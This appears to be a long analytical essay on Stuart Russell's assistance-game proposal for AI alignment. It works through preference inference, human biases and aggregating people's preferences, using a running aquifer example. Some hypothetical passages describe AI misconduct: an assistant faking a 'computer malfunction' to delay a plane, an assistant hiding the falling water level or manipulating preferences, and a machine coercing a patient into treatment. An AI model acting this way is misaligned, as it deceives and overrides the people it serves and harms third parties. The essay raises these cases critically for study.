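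Researchers in Russell's programme have dealt with part of this. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied a human who does not know her own reward function but can learn it from experience. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round she suggests a machine, the robot decides which one to play, and she sees the payout. The robot sees only her suggestions.

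If the robot wrongly assumes that she knows what she likes, it plays whichever machine she has suggested most often. If she always suggests the machine that has done best so far, the two can settle on an inferior one and never leave it. A robot that allows for her learning can make sure she tries every machine now and then, and under fairly mild conditions their average loss shrinks to zero. People who learn well on their own aren't always the easiest to help. Someone who sticks with a machine after a win and switches after a loss does badly alone, but each suggestion reveals her last payout, so a robot can use her suggestions to play as well as anyone could.

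This answers the objection for tastes people can discover by trying things. The proof requires them to try each option repeatedly, which works for desk layouts and lunch menus, but an aquifer may empty only once. The rewards also go to the person making the suggestions, so the manager could never learn anything about wells in another district this way.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) starts from the same observation, that people may not know their goals, and does not try to infer a reward function. Its assistant instead tries to maximise the influence of the human's actions on her surroundings. This avoids falsely assuming that people know their goals, but it increases a careless manager's influence as readily as a careful one's.

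### What a delay is worth

Even when the person is mistaken, an uncertain machine has one advantage over the standard kind, because its uncertainty slows it down. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that compares the best action it can take now with the expected result of asking a question first. Each question gives a person another chance to review the plan.

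Uncertainty also gives the machine a reason to avoid steps that it can't undo. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) analyses an assistance game in which the machine learns the true objective after a delay and can't learn any more about it before then. Such a machine should be reluctant to use up anything it might need to achieve the true objective. An assistant that still thinks the manager might care about future harvests has the same reason to leave water in the ground.

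Delay can prevent much of the harm from a bad plan. Suppose the assistant proposes a one-year trial instead of the full plan, and a harmful plan does a quarter of its damage in that year. If the manager did not know about the danger, she sees the water level fall and stops the pumps. The loss from harmful plans is then 0.3 × 2.5, or 0.75, instead of 3.0, a reduction of 2.25 that doesn't require anyone to explain the danger to her. If there is only an even chance that she notices in time, the expected reduction is still about 1.1.

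A trial can help even if she does not care, because it gives the villages time to complain and her employer time to replace her. She may also change her views. Russell relies partly on such changes. According to the reader's summary of *Human Compatible*, he thinks the machine's behaviour will change as people's ideas become more enlightened. Critch and Russell add that an assistant of this kind has less reason to deceive its user, because deception would spoil its evidence about what she wants. It should therefore have no general motive to hide the falling water level from her.

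This is a real benefit, and it is easy to underrate when the discussion is about perfect knowledge of a person's wishes. But it is a by-product of the assistant's uncertainty about what she wants, and the assistant has no doubts about whether she ought to want it. Once it is confident that she is indifferent, it has no reason to propose a trial. The protection therefore lasts only while the assistant is still learning, and it depends on someone using that time.

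### When a clumsy servant does less harm

A servant that understands its principal better isn't always safer for everyone else. In the example, suppose a share s of the plans she approves would empty the aquifer. The average value of an approved plan is then 4(1 − s) − 10s, or 4 − 14s, so a servant that carries out her wishes accurately does more good than harm only if s is below 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Above that, the district would be better off with a servant that got nothing done. In the example s is one half, so approved plans do 3 points of harm on average.

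The comparison also depends on how the clumsy servant fails. If it carries out only half of what she approves and otherwise does nothing, the expected result is −0.9, which is better than the accurate servant's −1.8. If it misreads her and acts anyway, the result can be as bad as the −4.2 from acting without asking.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider the same trade-off for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people at virtually all intellectual work. They point out that a fully aligned system will work towards bad outcomes if the people it serves have "thoughtless or even malicious goals". Someone who wants to use AGI to seize power needs it to be fairly well aligned, because nobody can carry out a long plan with a tool that does not reliably do what they want.

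They don't conclude that unreliable machines are safer, because they think a powerful system with goals of its own might disempower humanity altogether, which would be much worse than leaving the pumps off. They also observe that the conflict depends on whose goals count. If the system serves everyone with a moral claim, there is no one left for it to harm on its principals' behalf. They hope for systems aligned well enough to prevent a takeover without making catastrophic misuse likely, but warn that partial alignment could instead leave both risks high.

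Their distinction between matching a principal's current goals and following those goals as they change bears on the benefits of delay. A system that follows changing goals is better for a manager who may come to regret her plan, because it will stop when she does. It is also better for a manager who has no regrets and needs ten years of steady pumping to finish the job.

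## How does Russell answer the worry that machines will adopt people's faults?

Russell raises this worry himself in his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), where he imagines a listener who raids the fridge at night and doesn't want a robot that behaves the same way. He answers that the machine studies people to understand their motives and doesn't have to copy what they do. In *Human Compatible*, he compares the machine to a criminologist, who can study criminals without becoming one.

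This is a good answer to the fear of imitation. Like the robot that brings coffee without wanting any, the assistant won't start wanting to commit fraud because it sees the water manager falsify a return. But the inheritance argument doesn't depend on imitation. The assistant drains the aquifer only because the manager wants the plan. Russell therefore also has to show that a machine that understands her motives would do something better than carry them out.

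### What the bribe is for

Russell's main example is a passport official who takes bribes. The machine works out that he wants the money to feed his family and send his children to school. It helps him pay for the school in some other way, without taking bribes itself or helping him take more.

The example works because the bribe is only a means of paying the school fees, and the official would presumably be just as happy if the money came from somewhere else. Much bad conduct is like this, and the water manager's may be too. If she would empty the aquifer only to get bigger harvests for farmers who are going broke, her assistant can look for crops that need less water, or for leaks in the irrigation channels.

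But the harmless option may be worse for her. Suppose the thriftier crops are worth +3 to her and the pumping plan is worth +4. If she does not care about the villages, an assistant that serves only her will choose the pumps, however well it understands her motives. The official's bribes may likewise bring in more than any honest arrangement the machine could find. The machine will steer him away from bribes only if it also gives weight to the people who have to pay them. The bribe example therefore relies on Russell's further claim, made in the talk, that the robot must respect everybody's preferences and not just its user's.

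In *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil*, a post on an online forum, a reader of Russell's book said he could not see how a machine that learned from people who lie, steal and cheat would end up benevolent. One commenter replied, much as Russell would, that people usually lie and steal to satisfy some other preference, and that the machine should learn that preference. The reader accepted most of this but still thought that preferences alone do not deal with evil. He argued that if law and ethics also have to constrain what the machine learns, then human behaviour is no longer the "ultimate" source of information, which contradicts Russell's third principle. He seems to be right about cases where the harm is the goal or the easiest way to reach it.

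### Losing moves

Some bad choices are plain mistakes. Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, lost to a computer program, and at some point he made a move that cost him the game. A machine that assumed he was perfectly rational would conclude that he wanted to lose. Russell argues that the machine has to interpret people's actions through a model of human thinking and its limits. In *If We Succeed*, he makes the same point about chess and adds that the winner may have blundered too.

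If the manager wants good harvests for decades but signs a plan that will end them in twelve years, her signature is a mistake, like Lee's losing move. An assistant with an accurate model of people would treat the signature as weak evidence of her wishes, because people often sign things they don't fully understand. It would therefore not mistake her ignorance for indifference, as the assistant did in the earlier example. Whether machines can tell people's mistakes from their wishes by watching what they do is a separate and difficult problem.

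### Two films of a life

Russell's strongest reply rests on his definition of a preference. In *Human Compatible* he asks the reader to imagine watching two films, each showing in detail a whole life the reader might lead, and then choosing between them. The machine's task is to predict that choice. Russell calls for a separate predictive model of each person. In a passage that Nathan Gardels reprints in *Human-Compatible AI*, he denies that he wants to install any single system of values. He uses the word "preferences" instead of "values" because "values" sounds like morality.

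On this account people can be wrong about their own preferences. Russell's example is the durian, a strong-smelling fruit that some people love and others can't stand. He has never tried one, so he doesn't know whether he would prefer a future with plenty of it. He told the physicist Sean Carroll, in *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, about passengers who forced a plane to turn back because of the durian in its hold. He also described a sixteen-year-old who has to choose between becoming a coal miner and a librarian. The teenager has vague images of both jobs and little idea how much he would enjoy either. He has to find out by experience, because thinking harder won't tell him.

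The film test replaces a person's actual preferences (what she wants now, given her present beliefs) with something close to idealised preferences (what she would want under better conditions). Here the better condition is knowing how each life turns out. Russell doesn't present the test as a correction of people's wishes, but it has that effect.

This test also weakens the inheritance argument considerably. The manager who believes the winter rains refill the aquifer prefers the pumping plan today. But if she were shown one film of dry wells and abandoned farms and another of smaller harvests that last, she would choose the second. If her assistant aims at that choice, its success no longer depends on her false belief about the world. The test also covers false beliefs about one's own future tastes, like those of the man who leased a remote cabin for twenty years. The bleach case is easy,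 since nobody would choose the film with the toxic gas.

However, this protection depends on predicting a choice the machine can't observe, because nobody has ever chosen between two whole lives. The machine has to infer that choice from much smaller ones, and its forecast of each life has to be better than the person's own. It also needs to know which of her reactions to count. Russell told Carroll about work by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who distinguishes the self that lives through an experience from the self that remembers it. The remembering self gives most weight to the best or worst moment and to the ending. The experiencing self might therefore rate a film of a life with a long contented middle and a miserable last year highly, while the remembering self rates it badly. Russell suggests that the remembering self may have a point, since bad memories go on hurting, but he doesn't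 claim to have resolved the conflict.

The philosopher Ava Thomas Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, objects to the idea of preferences over complete lives. She imagines that fear of pain leads her to refuse a medical treatment she needs. A machine that serves her preferences over whole lives might conclude that she "really" wants the treatment, and then force or manipulate her into having it. If she strongly preferred not to be manipulated, Wright thinks, the machine would at best treat her like a child who won't take her medicine. She thinks the machine should first respect her refusal and then help with her fear. Russell could answer that most people would reject any film in which machines overrule them for their own good. That answer is reasonable, but it makes respect for a person's decisions depend on how much she values making them.

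Watching the films would not correct an error of ends. Preferences in Russell's sense cover how the world's future unfolds, so a film of the manager's life could include the villages running dry. The indifferent manager would watch those scenes and still choose the bigger harvests.

### Who may say that a preference is bad

Russell does not want AI researchers to decide what people's preferences should be. He follows the economist John Harsanyi, whose principle of preference autonomy makes a person's own preferences the final test of what is good or bad for that person. The principle is attractive because the alternative is a few engineers choosing values for everyone else. But it concerns only what is good for the person who has the preference, so it does not imply that the villagers must put up with whatever the manager prefers.

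Russell makes one cautious exception, for the wish that other people suffer. His model has two people, Alice and Bob. Alice's utility is her own well-being plus a *caring factor* multiplied by Bob's well-being:

U(Alice) = w(Alice) + C × w(Bob)

If C is positive, Alice is glad when Bob does well. If it is zero, she is indifferent to him, and if it is negative, she enjoys his misery. The exception removes negative values of C from the calculation.

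The pumping plan shows why a machine that serves several people needs this exception. The plan is worth +4 to the manager but −10 in total once everyone who depends on the aquifer is counted, so the others, whom we can call the villagers, lose 14 between them. For simplicity, we can assume they have no feelings about the manager either way. A machine that serves everyone adds her utility to theirs.

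| Manager's caring factor | Plan's value to her | Sum of both utilities | Sum with malice removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3 | −17 | −17 |
| 0 | +4 | −10 | −10 |
| −0.5 | +11 | −3 | −10 |
| −1 | +18 | +4 | −10 |

A manager with a caring factor of −1 enjoys the villagers' loss as much as they suffer from it, so the two cancel out in the sum and the plan goes ahead. With malice removed from the sum, the machine rejects the plan in every row. But the exception for malice changes nothing in the row for 0, because the indifferent manager does not want anyone to suffer. If the machine serves her alone, it still values the plan at +4.

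In an earlier essay, *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell went further, writing that some humans are evil and that the robot must be able to filter out value systems that are incompatible with the general welfare. To avoid imposing any one culture's values, he tentatively suggested a version of Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that one should act only on principles that everyone could follow. He argued that a reward function that gives other people's well-being "negligible or negative value" fails this test because nobody would get much reward if everyone had such a function.

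This filter would catch the indifferent manager as well as the malicious one. However, it assumes that everyone loses when everyone is indifferent, which is not always true. If every district pumped without regard for the others, most would end up worse off, but the district with the deepest wells might do well. Its manager could consistently wish for universal indifference. The filter would also give the machine a standard for judging preferences that it did not learn from anyone's behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with the third principle.

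Envy and pride are harder still. Suppose the manager does not care about the villages as such but takes pride in doing better than them, with a pride factor of 0.5. Her utility is then her own well-being plus half the difference between hers and theirs:

w(manager) + 0.5 × (w(manager) − w(villagers)) = 1.5 × w(manager) − 0.5 × w(villagers)

Multiplying a utility function by a positive number does not change the choices it leads to. Dividing this one by 1.5 gives w(manager) − ⅓ × w(villagers), which is the utility function of a malicious person with a caring factor of −⅓. A proud manager and a mildly sadistic one would make the same choices, so an assistant that saw only those choices could not tell them apart.

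Russell's slides for *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019) list sadism, pride and envy together as preferences to "zero out". He is more hesitant about pride and envy in *Human Compatible*, and *If We Succeed* lists relative preferences and positional goods, which people value because others have less of them, among the open problems. His hesitation is understandable. Hardly anyone would miss sadism, but much of ordinary life, from school prizes to smart kitchens, involves comparing oneself with others, and a machine that ignored these comparisons would leave out much of what people actually care about.

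Russell sets another limit in his correspondence with Gardels. If someone has a religious belief that requires killing you, he writes, we would say your right to life wins "every time". But adding up preferences does not by itself limit the weight of a belief in this way. If the victim's loss is 1,000 and each believer gains 1, then 1,001 believers outweigh the victim. The exception for malice doesn't help either, since the believers may take no pleasure in the death and want only to obey their god. Russell could reply that nearly everybody strongly prefers to live in a society where no majority may do this, and that those preferences belong in the sum. That would probably be enough in most real societies, but it makes the right to life depend on how many people want it.

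### Whether everyone's preferences can check one person's wish

For most harmful wishes, Russell relies mainly on counting everyone's preferences. *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, a review by someone who had worked at Russell's research centre, interprets the proposal as preference utilitarianism for all humans on the planet, in which the machine tries to maximise the total satisfaction of people's preferences. Russell told Gardels that such a machine would automatically respect different cultures, because an action that affected only one group would reflect only that group's preferences.

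Counting everyone restrains the indifferent manager, as the table shows, without anyone having to improve her character or decide what she ought to want. This is an answer to the inheritance argument, and it applies to errors of ends, which the film test cannot address.

But she may not want to buy such a machine. Russell calls this the Somalia problem. A man comes home hungry and asks his robot to make dinner. The robot tells him that people in Somalia need its help more urgently, and leaves. (In the TED talk it goes to South Sudan.) The robot has correctly worked out where it can do the most good, but few customers would pay for a robot that does this.

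Customers would rather have a machine that serves its owner. In the talk, Russell gives the example of an assistant that reminds a man of his anniversary dinner, which clashes with a meeting with the secretary-general. To resolve the clash, the assistant has delayed the secretary-general's plane with a "computer malfunction". In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, the host, summarising the book, points out that if every machine worked only for its owner, people who care less about others would benefit. Laws could forbid the worst behaviour, but a very capable machine would probably find loopholes and do legal but antisocial things, such as jumping queues.

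If a machine counts everyone but gives its owner extra weight, a weight large enough to make the robot saleable is far too large to protect the wells. Suppose dinner is worth 1 to the hungry man and the same hour's work is worth 100 to people in Somalia. The robot stays in the kitchen only if his well-being counts more than 100 times as much as theirs. But the manager's assistant will drain the aquifer if her well-being counts more than 3.5 times as much as the villagers', since 3.5 × 4 is 14. A rule that treats harming people differently from failing to help them could make the robot saleable and protect the wells, but it would be a moral rule, and adding up preferences does not supply one.

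People also disagree about facts. Russell's slides cite a theorem of Harsanyi's about people who share the same beliefs about the future. It shows that if a policy can't be improved for one person without making another worse off, it maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. When beliefs differ, according to a 2018 result by Critch, Russell and Desai, the weights shift towards the people whose predictions come true. Everyone can agree to this in advance because each person expects their own predictions to come true.

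Suppose the manager and the villagers start with equal weights. She puts the chance that the water level will fall this year at 10 per cent, and they put it at 90 per cent. If it falls, their weights become 1 to 9. This is a neat check on factual error, but it doesn't reward decency. An indifferent manager who forecasts the fall as well as the villagers do keeps all her weight. If the villagers are the ones who are wrong about groundwater, they lose influence over the plan, although they need the water just as much.

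### When most people are wrong

Counting everyone protects the villagers only while their losses are larger than other people's gains. Suppose twenty towns would each gain 1 from cheaper food. The plan is then worth 4 + 20 − 14, or +10, and the machine goes ahead even though no one is malicious or holds false beliefs. Some utilitarians would accept that result, but anyone who thinks it unjust needs a reason other than the sum of gains and losses.

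The total also requires a common scale for different people's well-being. Russell's slides mention Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary being who gets so much more satisfaction from resources than anyone else that a machine maximising the total would give it everything. A manager who really enjoyed her harvests more than the villagers minded their thirst would pose the same problem on a smaller scale.

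Russell's example of a mistake that most people might make together is enfeeblement, in which people hand over so much to machines that they lose their skills and independence. He told Carroll that machines would know we don't want such a future, and would at some point refuse to keep tying our shoelaces. When the 80,000 Hours host called this image patronising, Russell agreed that parent and child is the wrong model for the relationship, because people are supposed to be in charge, but he couldn't think of a good one.

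By the film test, a machine should hold back if people would reject a life of idleness. But people also decide which machines to build. Russell observes in *If We Succeed* that exertion is tiring, so we may build machines that give a little less weight to our long-term vigour and help a little more than they should. The mistake would then be in the design before the machine had observed anyone. Russell estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning to be competent, and he thinks they did so mostly because they had to.

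Children who grow up without that need may not miss it, and might even choose the idle film. Preferences change with experience, and Russell suspects that people absorb many of theirs from those around them. He warns that a machine might gradually mould someone's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, as the powerful already do through propaganda. His earlier essay proposes having the machine maximise the person's *original* reward function, so that it has no incentive to change her preferences. The assistant would then have no reason to manipulate the manager, but it would also be committed to her original indifference if she later came to care about the villages, and might even have a reason to keep her from meeting them. Russell ends his TED talk with the hope that we will "learn to be better people" in the process, but a machine tied to our original preferences has no reason to help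 with that.

Changeable preferences can also lead the people who are harmed to object less. The slides list "adaptive" preferences among the difficulties. Philosophers and economists use this term for wants that shrink to fit what a person can get. Villagers who have lived with dry taps for years may no longer ask for much water, so a machine that counted their present wishes would find only a weak objection to the plan. The film test would help if the machine could work out what the villagers would choose after seeing a life with plenty of water.

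Some people leave little or no behaviour to learn from. Russell acknowledged after the talk that books are mostly about kings, princes and elite white men, and he expects machines to allow for that bias. To do so, they would still have to guess what the missing people want. Future villagers also count in Russell's scheme, but the assistant can only estimate their preferences from those of people alive now. It can fairly easily infer that they will want drinking water, but almost all their other preferences are much harder to estimate.

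Animals are in an even weaker position, because the first principle mentions only human preferences. In the earlier essay, Russell remarks in passing that AI systems could be designed for other species, but that this is probably not an immediate concern. If the springs fed by the aquifer dry up, the harm to the fish counts only to the extent that people care about them.

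## Can behaviour reveal whether a choice was a slip or a real wish?

Russell's reply depends on the machine being able to tell whether a person who makes a losing move made a mistake or wanted to lose. Her choices depend on her preferences, but also on other influences, such as false beliefs, haste and temptation. The machine has to infer both the preferences and the other influences from her choices alone.

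### Mistakes as random noise

The most common human model in this field is *noisy rationality*, also known as Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that a person may pick any option but picks better ones exponentially more often:

P(option) ∝ exp(β × value of the option to her)

Here β measures how reliably she chooses. If β is 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best option. If β is 1 and she has two options, she picks the better one about 73 per cent of the time when it is worth 1 more to her, and about 95 per cent when it is worth 3 more. Inverse reward design uses the same formula to describe how a designer chooses an objective.

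This is a reasonable first guess, since people seem to take more care when more is at stake. It is still a working assumption in new research such as *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), which uses it to simulate the people who demonstrate tasks to its robots. But Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that it does not describe someone with limited powers of thought, because she would have to know the value of every option perfectly to choose with exactly these frequencies.

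The larger problem is that many human mistakes are systematic, while a model of noisy rationality treats them as random. Random mistakes cancel out over many choices, so a machine can correct for them by observing for longer. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes she could quit. A machine that assumes noisy rationality will predict quite accurately that she will smoke tomorrow, but it will also infer that she values smoking, and grow more confident of this with each cigarette.

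### Five seasons of over-pumping

A small calculation shows how much depends on the human model. Suppose the assistant considers two hypotheses about the manager equally likely. The first is that she values harvests more than the aquifer. The second is that she values the aquifer more but is short-sighted, so this summer's crop outweighs a dry well ten years away in her decisions. The assistant then watches her over-pump for five seasons in a row.

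If its human model assumes that she is nearly rational, someone who values harvests more will over-pump with probability 0.9, and someone who values the aquifer more will do so only by accident, with probability 0.2. Each season of over-pumping multiplies the odds that she values harvests more by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so five such seasons multiply them by about 1,845.

If the model allows for short-sightedness, both hypotheses predict over-pumping with probability 0.9. Each season then multiplies the odds by 1.

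| Seasons of over-pumping | Confidence that she values harvests more, assuming near-rationality | Confidence, allowing for short-sightedness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 81.8% | 50% |
| 2 | 95.3% | 50% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 50% |
| 5 | 99.95% | 50% |

The assistant with the better human model learns nothing from five seasons of her behaviour and would learn nothing from fifty. Its uncertainty is justified, and it still has reason to ask her or to propose a one-year trial. The other assistant is almost certain, so it has little reason to do either.

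A model that separates the hypotheses only slightly doesn't help much either. If they predict over-pumping with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.85, the assistant needs about 130 consecutive seasons of over-pumping to reach the same 99.95 per cent. And if the designer wrote 0.85 for a short-sighted manager when the true figure is 0.9, the assistant will gradually become certain that a woman who cares about the aquifer doesn't care about it.

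Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, ran a similar calculation about procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. A fully rational person would do it on the first day or never, but Alice leaves it until the last. After six days, a program that assumed she was nearly rational assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finished it on the ninth day, the program treated the whole sequence as noise, and its estimate went back to roughly where it had started. A program that allowed for short-sightedness never assigned a high probability to her not caring. The first program would have acted on its wrong estimate for three days before it was corrected, and the manager's assistant could empty a good part of the aquifer while waiting for a similar correction.

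Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that observing someone's choices sometimes cannot shift the odds at all. Their simulated user repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail, and misperceives the outcomes at a fixed rate. If a crop succeeds 30 per cent of the time and a farmer remembers half of her failures as successes, she will behave exactly like a clear-sighted farmer whose crop succeeds 65 per cent of the time. Standard classifiers that saw only the users' choices, up to 800 of them, identified the biased users with 50 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing. An observer who also saw the true outcomes could tell biased users from clear-sighted ones. The manager's assistant can likewise read the well data for itself, so it can rule out the possibility that the aquifer really does refill, but it still can't rule out the possibility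 that the manager would rather have the harvests.

### Any wish can fit any behaviour

These examples compare two hypotheses at a time. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong ask what a machine could learn if it considered every possible hypothesis and knew a person's whole *policy*, meaning what she would do in every situation she could face.

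They divide a person into two parts. The reward function R contains what she wants. The *planner* p contains all her rationality, bias and confusion, and turns any reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) fits her behaviour whenever p(R) = π, where π is her policy.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the two fit. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that produces this policy whatever the reward. So the manager's behaviour, even if the assistant knows all of it, rules out no account of what she wants. At least four kinds of pair fit:

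- She is perfectly rational, and wants to do exactly what she does at every moment.
- She is perfectly anti-rational, always picks the worst option, and hates everything she does.
- She wants nothing at all, and acts as she does out of pure reflex.
- She has recognisable wishes and recognisable human failings.

More observation cannot help, since the theorem already assumes that the machine can predict her behaviour perfectly. No policy the machine could adopt on her behalf is safe either, because for each one, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

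### Why the simplest explanation is no better

Scientists face this problem all the time, because endless theories fit any set of data, and they usually prefer the simple ones. More surprisingly, Mindermann and Armstrong claim that preferring simplicity doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Any pair that fits the manager contains enough information to reconstruct her policy, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for the policy alone. The first three pairs in the list come close to that minimum, because a program that contains the policy needs only a few more lines to add "and she wants exactly this" or "and she wants nothing".

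The believable pair needs much more detail, because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A believable planner has to include such details, and people disagree about which of them count as irrational. A preference for simpler explanations therefore counts against the one we would accept.

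It also fails to distinguish a wish from its opposite. Suppose we reverse the reward function in the believable pair, so that she wants the aquifer drained wherever she had wanted it saved, and also reverse the planner, so that she pursues the opposite of whatever she wants. The two changes cancel and her behaviour stays the same, while the program is longer by little more than two minus signs.

Parts of this argument are not fully rigorous. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the results hold only for languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that the believable pair is more complex than the others, and they support this with evidence from psychology and the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. But the point about reversed wishes is more worrying than the conjecture and doesn't depend on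 it.

Nobody would take the anti-rational manager seriously, and Mindermann and Armstrong would agree. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often match. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so people must be relying on shared assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Mindermann and Armstrong compare this to David Hume's argument that a description of how things are cannot establish how they ought to be without a further premise.

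### Assumptions that have to come from somewhere else

They call these further premises *normative assumptions*. These are assumptions about the planner, the reward function or both that favour one pair of planner and reward function over another, even though both pairs predict the same behaviour.

The posts titled *Normative assumptions* give the example of assuming that people's stated regrets are often correct. If the manager says every autumn that she wishes she had pumped less, this assumption counts against the pair in which she got exactly what she wanted. Without it, her complaint is just more behaviour, which an assistant could explain as a habit of speech. The assumption helps somewhat when combined with a preference for simplicity, but people also express regret out of politeness, or because things turned out badly by chance. One remedy is to ask them which regrets are genuine.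 An assistant that relied on regret alone might also try to minimise it, most easily by keeping the manager from finding out about the wells. *Normative assumptions* extends the idea from regret to other things people say about themselves.

*Learning (meta-)preferences*, another forum post, proposes that something counts as a bias only if the person herself regards it as one, at some level. If the manager says she wishes she could think further ahead, her short-sightedness is a bias, and the assistant should look past it. If she says that farmers on the edge of bankruptcy have to put the short term first, her short-sightedness is part of what she wants. This rule is attractive because it leaves the judgement to her, but the assistant could still steer her answer by how it words the question. The post therefore suggests relying on evidence that the machine can't influence, such as her behaviour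 over the previous year. It also observes that the design of an assistance game doesn't specify whether the machine should trust what people do or what they say when the two conflict.

### The long way round to the cafe

Researchers can still make progress despite the theorem if they are willing to make assumptions. Evans and colleagues assumed that people are noisily rational apart from two failings, false beliefs and a kind of short-sightedness known as hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter treats a reward d days away as worth 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures her impatience. If k is 1, she prefers 100 dollars today to 110 dollars tomorrow, but prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the 100 dollars.

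One program analysed the routes that simulated people took through a small grid of streets to find lunch. The grid had a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. A *naive* discounter who prefers the cafe sets off by the shortest route, passes a donut shop, and goes in. A *sophisticated* one knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop. The program tested many combinations of preferences, beliefs about which places were open, impatience and noise, and used Bayes' rule to calculate which were likely to have produced the observed route.

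In one test, a person ate donuts on two days out of three, and on the other day took the long way round to the cafe. A program that allowed only for noise inferred that she preferred donuts, and could explain the detour only as a mistake. The full program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe, because avoiding temptation explains the detour well. Evans and colleagues showed the same three routes to 50 people, and 54 per cent also thought she preferred the cafe.

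The agreement is less impressive than it sounds because the 54 per cent had a margin of error of 7 points, so the group may have been evenly split. The program was also judged against other people's guesses, since the simulated walker had no preferences except those the programmer gave her. In another test, 71 people wrote their own explanations of a single route without knowing whether the walker's beliefs were accurate. For each of the two routes, the program's three most plausible explanations matched the people's, and both ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation. The program could therefore reproduce the range of explanations people give for an ambiguous choice, even when it could not identify a single best one.

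The detour shows how a machine might break the 50–50 tie in the last column of the table. Suppose the manager asks her assistant in January to impose a limit on July's pumping that she won't be able to lift. Someone who values the aquifer but knows her own weakness might do this with probability 0.3, say, and someone who simply prefers harvests with probability 0.01. One such request moves even odds to 30 to 1 in favour of the short-sighted manager, which is stronger evidence than the machine could get from watching her pump for any number of seasons. A naive manager, however, would never make the request, because she expects to behave well in July.

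In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an earlier version of their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) explain why the method of Evans and colleagues works. The program is limited to six planners, none of them anti-rational, so it can often find a sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann do not mean this as a criticism, since any method needs some assumptions. Here, the normative assumptions are in the list of planners.

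### When the machine knows the bias exactly

Even a correct model of how a person plans may not be enough to tell whether a choice was a slip or a real wish. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers a machine that knows exactly how a person discounts the future and has unlimited data on what she does. In the paper's example, a woman values joining a gym at −1, exercising at −16, and the benefits that follow at 30. She divides the value of anything t steps away by t + 1, so the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1, and she joins. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home.

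A far-sighted adviser would tell her to exercise, since without discounting the plan is worth 13. But another woman might get 1 from owning the membership card and only 10 from the benefits of exercise. She would also join and go home, and for her that would be the right decision. An adviser who saw only what the two women did could not tell which of them to encourage to exercise.

Skalse and Abate prove that, in almost any environment, even the exact frequencies of a person's noisy choices don't separate a slip from a real wish. In such an environment, every reward function has a counterpart that leads to the same noisy behaviour in a short-sighted person but makes a different far-sighted policy best. Their result covers one environment at a time, so watching the same person in several might narrow the possibilities, as other researchers have found for people who discount consistently.

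So knowing how short-sighted the manager is does not tell the assistant what she would choose if she weren't. The assistant needs to know that choice because the film test is about whole lives.

### Newer work on biased people

Several recent methods try to infer more from behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, including Russell, study a person who is still learning what she likes, such as someone trying out film genres. If she learns well enough that her average loss shrinks to zero, a machine can identify her best option but generally can't learn anything else about her preferences. Someone who always picks the same film may love it, or may like all films equally. An assistant could learn that the manager prefers the pumping plan without learning whether it is worth 4 to her or 0.4, and it would need that number to weigh her gain against the villagers' loss. If she instead comes to choose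 with the frequencies that noisy rationality predicts, the assistant can infer the number from how often she picks inferior options.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021), which Russell co-wrote, shows that when people make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, an observer can work out exactly how they weigh one kind of mistake against the other, even if they decide imperfectly. Harder cases are more informative. If an ideal inspector closes wells whenever the risk of contamination is above 20 per cent, she must think a missed contamination is four times as bad as a needless closure. An observer would learn nothing about this from wells that are obviously clean or obviously filthy, because every inspector treats them alike.

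Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, estimate what a driver is paying attention to from how she drives. This matters because a driver who passes too close to a cyclist may not have noticed him. The researchers tested the method on simulated drivers in traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, but have not yet tested it on inattentive real drivers.

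*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) treats people's actions as indications of a goal, without assuming that they are trying to optimise anything. It trains a system on examples of behaviour for which the goal is already known. This can pick up biases that no one has named. But somebody has to supply the correct goals for the training examples, and their judgement then serves as a normative assumption. Supplying the goal is easy when it is to pick up a block, but no one has a dataset of what water managers truly wanted.

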